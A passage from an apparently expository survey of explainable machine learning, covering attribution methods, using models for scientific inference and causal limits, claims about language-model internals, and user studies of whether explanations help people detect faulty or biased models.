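| Change one thing and compare | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use slopes | Gradient | Gradient similarity | Attribution patching |
| Add up slopes along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
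| Fit a linear function | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

The similarity is useful because a method's weakness in one column often has a counterpart in another. For instance, single removal and leave-one-out both undervalue duplicated information. Zhang and colleagues also suggest looking for techniques in one field that have no equivalent in another.

But the same technique can be used to answer different questions. The averaging model has a single parameter, with the value 5. Removing any input feature changes its output by 0, removing the training value 9 changes it by 2, and setting the parameter to zero changes it by 5. Each is an exact result of making one change and comparing outputs, but none could replace another. The "path" in the table is a line between two inputs to a finished model for integrated gradients, and the history of training for TracIn. Removing a training example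 means retraining the model, so chance affects the result in a way it doesn't when changing an input to a fixed model.

Zhang and colleagues say that the three kinds of attribution offer different perspectives and complementary information, and they recommend using them together. Even all three together would not be enough to answer some questions. For example, the trial and hospital models from the earlier thought experiment could match on all three kinds of score, although the drug worked only in the trial.

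## Questions about the model and questions about the world

The trial and hospital models could match on every attribution score because those scores describe a model, not the drug's effect on patients. Yet scientists often analyse models to learn about the world. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) mentions studies that use explanation methods to find out what predicts crop yields, personality traits and seasonal rainfall. Researchers usually know that such results describe a model, but they often imply that the results also hold for the crops or the people.

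### Audit and inference

Freiesleben and colleagues separate two reasons for analysing a model. In a model audit, an auditor wants to learn about the model itself, for instance to debug it or check that it meets legal and ethical norms. The auditor already has something to compare the model with, such as medical knowledge or a law against discrimination, and treats the model with suspicion. In scientific inference, a scientist uses the model to learn about the part of the world that the training data describe. Because the scientist doesn't have the answer yet, this requires some trust in the model.

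The two purposes also call for different inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues accept methods that create unrealistic inputs when the goal is to audit a model, but not when it is to draw inferences about the world, because a model's output for a patient who could not exist provides no information about real patients.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend auditing and improving a model several times before drawing scientific conclusions from it. This is sensible, but an auditor can compare a model only with what people already know. A real discovery may conflict with that knowledge just as much as an error does, so the auditor can't always tell them apart.

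### The school grades example

Freiesleben and colleagues explain their method through a fictional researcher, Laura, who uses real data from two Portuguese public schools. The mathematics dataset covers 395 students and includes their age, study time, parents' education and grades, which range from 0 to 20. Laura wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills, and she uses grades in Portuguese and mathematics to represent them.

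She starts with a linear model of the mathematics grade, where $x_p$ is the Portuguese grade and 12.55 is its average:

$$\hat{y} = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x_p - 12.55)$$

A student with an average Portuguese grade has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for this slope is 0.63 to 0.91. Every number in the equation stands for something about the students, so Laura can draw conclusions about them directly from the equation, provided the relationship is a straight line and the errors behave as the model assumes.

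Laura then trains a neural network on all the available features. The mean squared error on the test set falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so the typical error falls from 4 grade points to about 3. Some of this improvement probably comes from the extra features rather than the network's flexibility. The network's weights don't stand for anything about the students. A large weight could raise or lower the predicted grade, or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights.

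Some researchers hope to find meanings for a network's individual parts. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that this will work in general, citing a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They propose treating the whole network as a representation of the students and using five steps to extract the answer to one question at a time.

The first step is to write the question as a mathematical quantity. Laura asks what mathematics grade to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade:

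$$Q = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$$

In the second step, she checks whether an ideal predictor could answer this question. For a model that minimises squared error, the ideal predictor $m$ gives the average target for each combination of features, $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. It uses every feature, while Laura's question mentions only one, so she has to average over the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_p\big] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p]$$

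The first equality is the tower rule: a group's average equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their sizes. The second substitutes the ideal predictor. Laura can therefore answer her question if she also knows how the other features vary among students with each Portuguese grade.

An invented example shows why the weighting matters. Suppose study time is the only other feature. Among students with a 16 in Portuguese, the ideal predictor gives 12 for those who study little and 15 for those who study a lot. If 80% of these students study a lot, their average mathematics grade is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 15 = 14.4. An ordinary partial dependence plot, a common way to graph a feature's effect on a model's predictions, would instead use the share of all students who study a lot. If that share is 30%, the plot gives 12.9, which is 1.5 points below the average for students with a 16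 in Portuguese.

The third step is to turn the derivation into a procedure for any model $\hat{m}$, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a property descriptor:

$$g(\hat{m})(x_p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{m}(X) \mid X_p = x_p]$$

This is a conditional partial dependence plot. A property descriptor must give the right answer for the ideal predictor, and it must be continuous, so that a model close to the ideal one gives an answer close to the right one. Slopes, unlike averages, fail this condition, because adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10. Even a very accurate model can therefore have gradients that reveal little about the world.

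In the fourth step, Laura estimates the answer from the data she has. Few students have any particular grade, so she makes six copies of the data and shifts the Portuguese grades in them by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down. For each grade $i$, she averages the network's predictions for the $n_i$ original and shifted students who have it:

$$\hat{g}(i) = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{x \,:\, x_p = i} \hat{m}(x)$$

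She shifts the grades because students' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. The shifted students are realistic only if someone with a 12 could easily have got a 15. The resulting curve suggests that the mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between 8 and 17.

The last step is to measure the uncertainty, which has two sources. The network differs from the ideal predictor (model error), and Laura has only a limited number of students over whom to average its predictions (estimation error). The expected model error, in squared units, is

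$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ME}] = \big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g(\hat{m})]\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big[g(\hat{m})\big]$$

Laura can estimate the variance by retraining the network on resampled data and seeing how much the curve moves. She can't measure the first term, the squared bias, without the ideal predictor, so she assumes it is zero when she computes her confidence intervals. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and untestable. If every retrained network smoothed out the same sharp bend, the interval there would be narrow but in the wrong place.

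The intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, with most of the uncertainty coming from model error. Very few students scored below 8, so the weak relationship in that part of the curve may not be real.

Laura could also have skipped the network and averaged the mathematics grades in her data for each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that the example needs machine learning, and they advise against their method when a more direct one is more reliable. They recommend it when the features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or lies in the future. A model trained on the few complete cases can then help estimate the missing targets.

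They match several existing methods with questions about the world:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What is the best estimate of the target if we know only this feature? | Conditional partial dependence plot |
| How much worse would predictions be without this feature? | Conditional feature importance |
| How does the best estimate for one case change with this feature if the others stay fixed? | Individual curve, for combinations of values that really occur |
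| What is this feature's fair share in one prediction? | Observational Shapley values |

A feature can receive a fair share of a prediction without being related to the target, because observational Shapley values also give credit to suppressor variables.

### Questions that the model cannot answer

If we couldn't answer a question by analyzing the ideal predictor, we can't answer it by analyzing a real model trained on the same features. The ideal predictor for the pneumonia data would still assign asthmatic patients a lower risk, since the features don't include treatment. Data from more patients and a better algorithm would only make the estimate of that risk more precise.

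With images and sound, it is hard to translate between the concepts scientists ask about and the model's features. A biologist may ask about cells, for example, but the features are pixels. The method also gives unreliable answers about cases unlike those in the data. A high test error can mean either that the model is poor or that the features contain little information about the target, and the second possibility can itself be a scientific finding.

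The most important limit concerns causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, often called the ladder of causation. Questions about association ask what tends to occur together, such as whether students with better Portuguese grades also do better in mathematics. Questions about intervention ask what would happen if someone changed something, such as whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether one student who isn't a native speaker would have done better in mathematics if tutored at a young age. Evidence from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher level.

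Each level has a version about the model and another about the world:

| Level | About the pneumonia model | About pneumonia patients |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do asthmatic patients get lower predicted risks? | Do asthmatic patients die less often? |
| Intervention | Would their average predicted risk rise if someone switched off the asthma feature? | Would more of them die if hospitals sent them home? |
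| Counterfactual | Would this patient's predicted risk have been higher without the asthma entry? | Would this patient, who survived in intensive care, have died at home? |

Anyone who can run the model on the patients' records can answer all three questions about the model, but only the first question about the patients. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that many papers on causality in explanation methods deal only with causes of a model's prediction, which need not be causes of the outcome.

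A supervised model can sometimes help with causal questions, but only with extra assumptions. Suppose that study time is the only thing that affects both grades, and that Portuguese grades don't affect study time. The 12.9 from the invented example would then be the average mathematics grade if every student reached a 16 in Portuguese and their study time stayed the same. The ordinary partial dependence plot of an ideal predictor gives a causal effect if the other features meet a condition called the backdoor criterion. Roughly, they must account for all the common causes of the outcome and the feature in question, and none of them may be a consequence of that feature. A researcher can't tell from the model whether this is true and needs outside knowledge to decide.

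### Link uncertainty

Outside knowledge is also central to the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. This is a reply to the common view that scientists can't understand the world through a model they don't understand.

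Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even though this preference is mild. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. Finding that out required surveys and housing research, and knowing whether someone ran the model with coins or on a computer would not have helped. The research came many years later and gave the model some limited support.

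Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that detects melanoma from photographs of skin has a strong link to its subject, because dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Its training images mostly show white skin, so the link is weak for other patients.
- Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 conditions. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test doesn't distinguish people who will develop it. The network may partly track doctors' decisions instead of disease.
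- A third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

Other evidence undermines the last inference, which is a published claim about the world. The researchers themselves noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, neither of which comes from hormones before birth. Sullivan also cites research against the theory and against a connection between facial features and sexual orientation. The network's accurate predictions show that the photographs contain information about how people identify, but not where that information comes from.

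These cases show that evidence about the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are equally opaque. Testing the effect of opacity would require varying it while keeping the evidence the same. The pneumonia project comes close to this. Its neural networks presumably had the same flaw as its rules, but people found the flaw only because they could read a rule. Opacity can therefore leave a weak link undetected.

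Sullivan accepts that scientists need to know roughly what a network relies on, and suggests that saliency maps (attributions displayed as highlighted parts of an image) can show this, such as when a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, attributions highlighted the watermark even when it had played no part in training, so these methods are less reliable than this part of Sullivan's argument requires.

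Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes a more general case for interpretability. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and for any new prediction, some of them make it. An estimate of a model's error must therefore rest on assumptions that the data can't fully justify, and people have to be able to examine these assumptions. Examining them is harder for a neural network, whose assumptions are much more complex than those of a traditional scientific theory. Scorzato concludes that statistics alone can't establish reliability. The argument has less force when a model only suggests candidates, such as new drugs or materials, that someone then checks independently. Scorzato acknowledges that in this case it is the later check that must be reliable.

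Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the comparison with Schelling's model. Sullivan defends a similar comparison in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, which treats machine learning models as highly idealised toy models. Jensen argues that they are closer to phenomenological models, which describe observed patterns without explaining them. In Jensen's view, their link to the data is already good, but knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the patterns is missing. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty.

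The asthma case fits Jensen's description better than Sullivan's. Asthmatic patients did die less often, so the model's link to the recorded deaths was sound, but the model did not include the mechanism, which was intensive care. Sullivan could count evidence about mechanisms as part of the link, and the disagreement would then be partly about words. Jensen's term is still more useful to a researcher because it specifies what kind of evidence to look for.

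Sullivan has since given opacity a larger role, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model when mistakes would do more harm. By this standard, an opaque model could produce a list of candidate genes for laboratory tests, but a rule for sending patients home would need much more scrutiny.

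### A finding about the pancreas

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) builds on Sullivan's argument to defend explanations produced after training. Critics object that such explanations only approximate the model, and Oh replies that science has always relied on approximations. An explanation can be useful if its users state its limits, turn it into hypotheses and test them. On this view, knowledge comes from combining the model's behaviour, the explanation method, expert knowledge and new measurements, rather than from the explanation alone.

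Oh's main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained sections of human pancreas and used attention and attribution methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered to the predictions. The best network focused on nerve structures and on alpha and delta cells, whereas most research on the disease concerns beta cells, which make insulin. The explanations also drew the researchers' attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones.

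The team then measured the distance from fat cells to islets in micrometres. They compared people with and without diabetes using a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, donor group and staining method. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. This result doesn't depend on whether the attributions were faithful to the network, because anyone can measure the distance without the network.

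The measurement confirmed an association. The researchers suggest that substances from the fat cells may impair the islets, but the disease might instead change the tissue, or something else might cause both. Testing their explanation would require an experiment. The result about alpha and delta cells needs similar caution, since a consequence of a disease can predict it better than its cause does. The same team produced both the hypothesis and the measurements, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

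Oh's general defence is weaker than this example. Physicists who ignore friction usually know which way their answer will be wrong and roughly by how much. SHAP users often know neither, as the functions with identical scores showed. Oh admits that the argument relies mainly on one case study and doesn't offer a way to measure how accurate an explanation has to be. In the pancreas study, the follow-up measurement made this less important, because a misleading attribution would have wasted some of the team's time but probably not led to a false conclusion about fat cells.

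### Claims about the inside of language models

The three levels also apply to studies of a model's internal activity. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who study language models often describe their results at a higher level than their evidence supports. They illustrate the levels with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

If a simple classifier can predict refusal from the activity in one layer, that layer contains information about refusal. This association doesn't show that the layer helps to produce refusal, since something in an earlier layer could affect both the layer's activity and the refusal.

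If the researcher replaces the activity in that layer and the model refuses more often, this intervention shows that changing the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't establish that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work against new ways of tricking the model.

A counterfactual question concerns one case. For example, if a prompt tricked the model into a harmful answer, a researcher might ask what change in the model's activity would have made it refuse. The researcher has to specify what stays fixed, and the answer may not apply to any other prompt.

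Joshi and colleagues describe several common gaps between evidence and claims. Changing a group of components may be sufficient to alter a behaviour without being necessary, because changing other components could have the same effect. A direction in the model's activity that controls politeness, for example, may also affect other things, so this control doesn't prove that the direction represents only politeness.

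They find a similar gap in feature attribution when someone uses a word's score at one input to describe how the model behaves in general. The general claim concerns an average over many inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of inputs to which the claim applies, and $i$ is the word. Researchers would also have to check that the result doesn't depend on their choice of baseline. Joshi and colleagues class the original score as evidence of association. That seems too harsh for single removal, because deleting a word and rerunning the model is an intervention on the input, but one input is too few to support a claim about the whole distribution.

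Some researchers reply that they don't need precise causal claims if a method works on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail on the goal. For instance, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed.

To find out how common the mismatch is, they ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, assigned each claim a level for its method and a level for its wording, with some human oversight. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. The average share of such claims was highest in papers on circuits (groups of components that carry out a task), at 64%,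 and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

The percentage depends heavily on how one reads a few words. The coding rules treat "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, even when the authors hedge or use the words by convention. Reclassifying 12 claims that relied only on such conventions lowers the percentage to 47%. Seven language models scored the same claims with identical instructions, and their percentages ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on the level of the wording was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

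The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, which adds to the doubt. Its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, but its coding rules put "encodes" two levels higher. A study that trains a classifier on a model's activity and reports that the model "encodes" a concept would therefore have a two-level gap under the rules but none under the checklist.

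Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the wording, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are wrong. The study does support the narrower conclusion that the field's vocabulary often leaves unclear whether a result is an association, an effect of an intervention or something stronger.

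## What people can do with an explanation

A correctly worded result about a model can still be useless to a doctor or a loan applicant, because their tasks differ from a researcher's. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They found that what people need from an explanation depends on whether they build a model, look for its faults or use its results, and on the stage of the project.

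Suppose that a bank's model recommends refusing a loan to a 62-year-old. Several people might then want an explanation:

| Task | What the person needs to know | What feature scores leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer looks for faults | Does the model rely on a cue that will fail in use? | Whether the cue has a real connection to repayment |
| A loan officer decides whether to follow the advice | Is the model right about this applicant? | Whether the prediction is correct |
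| The applicant contests the refusal | Did the bank have an unacceptable reason? | Which reasons are acceptable |
| The applicant seeks recourse | What could I change, and what would happen then? | Which features a person can change, and what else would change with them |

### The watermark on the horse pictures

In a well-known case, heatmaps, which display attributions as colours on an image, revealed a fault. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They compared a deep neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches of an image. The two were about equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for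 the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output backwards through its calculations until every pixel $p$ has a score $R_p$. The scores add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The network's highest scores were on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were on a copyright watermark in the lower left corner of some pictures. The researchers then looked through the dataset and found similar watermarks in about 20% of the pictures with horses. Nobody had reported this in the decade or so that people had been using the dataset.

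They then removed the watermark from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

They also measured how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings, by comparing the average positive score outside the box that marks the object with the average inside it:

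$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive score outside the box}}{\text{average positive score inside the box}}$$

The Fisher vector classifier had an especially high ratio for boats, which it recognised mainly by the water. It labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow and can miss things, so Lapuschkin and colleagues built SpRAy, a tool that groups similar heatmaps from a whole dataset. For horses, it found four groups of heatmaps, which highlighted horses with riders, hurdles at riding events, watermarks in upright pictures, and watermarks in wide pictures. It also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square inputs, so they had filled the edges of each picture by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain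 blue strips, which the network had learned to use.

Much of this success is due to the task, since a watermark is small, easy to see, and clearly irrelevant to anyone who knows what a horse is. The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, but they had to search the dataset to learn why the watermark helped, and edit pictures to confirm that the classifier depended on it. Those extra steps were necessary because attributions can highlight a watermark even when the network has never seen one in training, as they did in the later experiment by Clark and colleagues.

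Whether a strategy counts as a fault can also depend on how the model is used. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game at a superhuman level, and its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table. This works in the video game, but a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong nudges.

### When nobody suspects the cue

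Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts examining their own classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would help someone find a fault without having a particular one in mind. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training picture in one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures from other classes changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For a sound network, the figure was below 10%.

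On the visual similarity scale used to compare heatmaps, 0.2–0.4 is weak and 0.5–0.7 is moderate. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method, to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. That is a good result for someone who already suspects the tag. But the sound network's heatmaps also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to that ideal, so a user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the sound network relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

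Pictures without the tag were a harder test. On these, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the faulty and sound networks. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown cue. This seems right, because separately trained networks can have different heatmaps for many reasons, a user normally has only one network to look at, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

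The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training examples, or TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that someone has defined in advance, such as stripes. The median ratings were:

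| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who had no warning somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Only participants given both a warning and TCAV rejected it. This is mostly because people had to recognise a fault that nobody had described to them. TCAV's advantage may come partly from presentation, since it names the suspicious concept, while a heatmap only colours part of a picture. But somebody has to think of the concept before TCAV can test it.

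*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of faulty and sound models, and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown cues. If so, part of the problem may be how people read the explanations, since users would not always notice a difference that an evaluator can measure.

Another experiment included fake explanations as a control. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 online participants bar charts of feature scores for pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices. One model in each pair had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice, which was always the New York model because the test used New York listings.

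People who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 61.6% of the time, which looks like a modest success compared with guessing. But people who saw random scores were right 54.8% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the features:

| Explanation | 19 numeric features | With 8 more features, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Ridge regression, a simple linear model | 55.1% | 46.7% |

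Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown random scores chose the model with the smaller error on each example. With the extra features, that rule would have been right for six of the ten examples, so the benefit of SHAP there is closer to 9 percentage points than to 19. Every explanation appeared in the same kind of bar chart, so presentation can't account for the differences between the methods. The data and the choice of examples mattered at least as much as the method.

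### Accepting or rejecting advice

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation has to judge whether it's right this time. If the model is right with probability $p$, and people decide correctly with probability $a$ when it's right and $b$ when it's wrong, their accuracy with its help is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

People do better than the model alone only if they correct more of its mistakes than they add by rejecting good advice. An explanation should ideally raise both $a$ and $b$. If it only makes people agree with the model more often, $a$ rises and $b$ falls.

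Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that many earlier studies were unsuited to measuring this benefit. In one of them, people detected deceptive reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI system that provided explanations. But the system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done even better by always agreeing with it.

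Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Of their 1,626 participants, some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

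On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. They reached 88% when LIME's highlights were added. On all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence alone.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With $p = 0.84$, a rise of one percentage point in $a$ cancels a fall of about five points in $b$, so a small change in average accuracy can hide a much larger loss on the cases where a human check matters most. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to most people,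 who may have learned to rely on it less.

A poor attribution method doesn't seem to be the main reason for these results, because highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than LIME's. Changing the presentation to show evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure made people less inclined to agree with it, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The larger problem is the task, since LIME can identify the words that led a model to call a review positive whether or not the review is positive, so its highlights support wrong answers as well as right ones.

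People's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of its value here. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with the best human-chosen highlights, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence, but the highlights did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Trained professionals can be misled in a similar way. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability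 of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

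The heatmaps did highlight irrelevant areas, such as bones with the low density typical of old age, so the attribution method was not at fault here. But a clinician who saw a highlighted bone still had to work out that the model was using it as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought a description in words might work better than an image. The use of images and the lack of training are therefore plausible causes, although the study didn't compare heatmaps with text.

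A smaller study of radiologists had much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 scans, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But the heatmaps always came second, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same scan again. A fairer test would show half of the scans with heatmaps first. The heatmaps also usually marked the tumours correctly, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a model is wrong.

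### Explanations in words

Describing an attribution in words might solve the problem of reading a heatmap. Results from 2026 suggest that the content of the description matters more than how well it reads. In Hong and Roth's experiment with 1,204 pairs of questions, described earlier, a plain template that named the highest-scoring sentence made one language model much better at predicting another's answers. When a third model rewrote the attribution results as a single fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 percentage points.

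The models' own explanations varied just as much. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering helped the most, while a justification written afterward added only 3 to 4.5 points. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that a passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly expected the model to decline a question about when the Eastern office was founded. In another case, the reasoning led the predictor to expect no answer, but the model gave one.

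Reasoning by Llama 3, one of the models tested, improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, so an explanation's content, including how much of the passage it covered, explains these results better than its fluency does. Because a language model made the predictions, the experiment doesn't show whether people would benefit similarly. Predicting a model's answer is also a different task from judging whether that answer is right.

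Another approach is to let experts see where explanations disagree. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows two versions of SHAP, LIME and the model's own if-then rules side by side. They tried it on German credit records and weather data. Three specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and for avoiding too much trust in a prediction, although the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting the rules with the scores. This is encouraging evidence about presentation, but it comes from the opinions of three people, and people can like explanations that don't make them more accurate, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did.

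### Contesting a decision

The 62-year-old who wants to contest the refusal only needs to know whether the bank used a reason it shouldn't have. Age can support a discrimination complaint, but it's no use as advice because applicants can't change it. A bank that lists only features people can change would therefore leave out the one this applicant most needs to know about.

Contesting a decision also requires knowing the real reason for it. Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. For example, a bank could justify refusing a loan by truthfully pointing out that the applicant has high debts, which are a sensible reason to refuse, even though the model would have approved the loan for a younger person with the same debts. Freiesleben and König object to researchers promoting explanation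 methods by showing that the results look intuitive, because an explanation should help people decide whether to trust a model, not persuade them to.

A bank may also have an interest in hiding the real reason. Freiesleben and König note that researchers have altered models so that SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations give almost any result they want. In their view, each method still correctly describes some aspect of the model. They advise using several kinds of evidence, because it's much harder to fool every method at once.

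The most direct way to test the complaint about age is to change the age on the application and run the model again. The result isn't always conclusive, because a model may use a protected attribute only to correct another measurement, as in the earlier example about sex. A court or regulator would then need the bank's data, its decisions for other applicants, and the law on which uses of age are acceptable.

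### Recourse in the world

An applicant who asks for recourse wants advice, but following advice that changes a model's output may not change the outcome the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues observe that people usually assume a recommended change will do both. In their example, treating a symptom can lower a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has the disease causing it, without curing the disease.

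The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose that people with at least three credit cards repay their loans 95% of the time and everyone else 80%. People with stable finances tend to have more cards, but the cards themselves don't affect repayment. A bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 90%. An applicant with one card can open two more, which raises the prediction from 80% to 95%. The applicant's finances haven't changed, so the real chance of repayment is still 80%.

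The advice can stop working if enough people follow it. If 1,000 people already had three cards and another 1,000 open new ones, the repayment rate in the combined group is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.95 + 1000 \times 0.80}{2000} = 87.5\%$$

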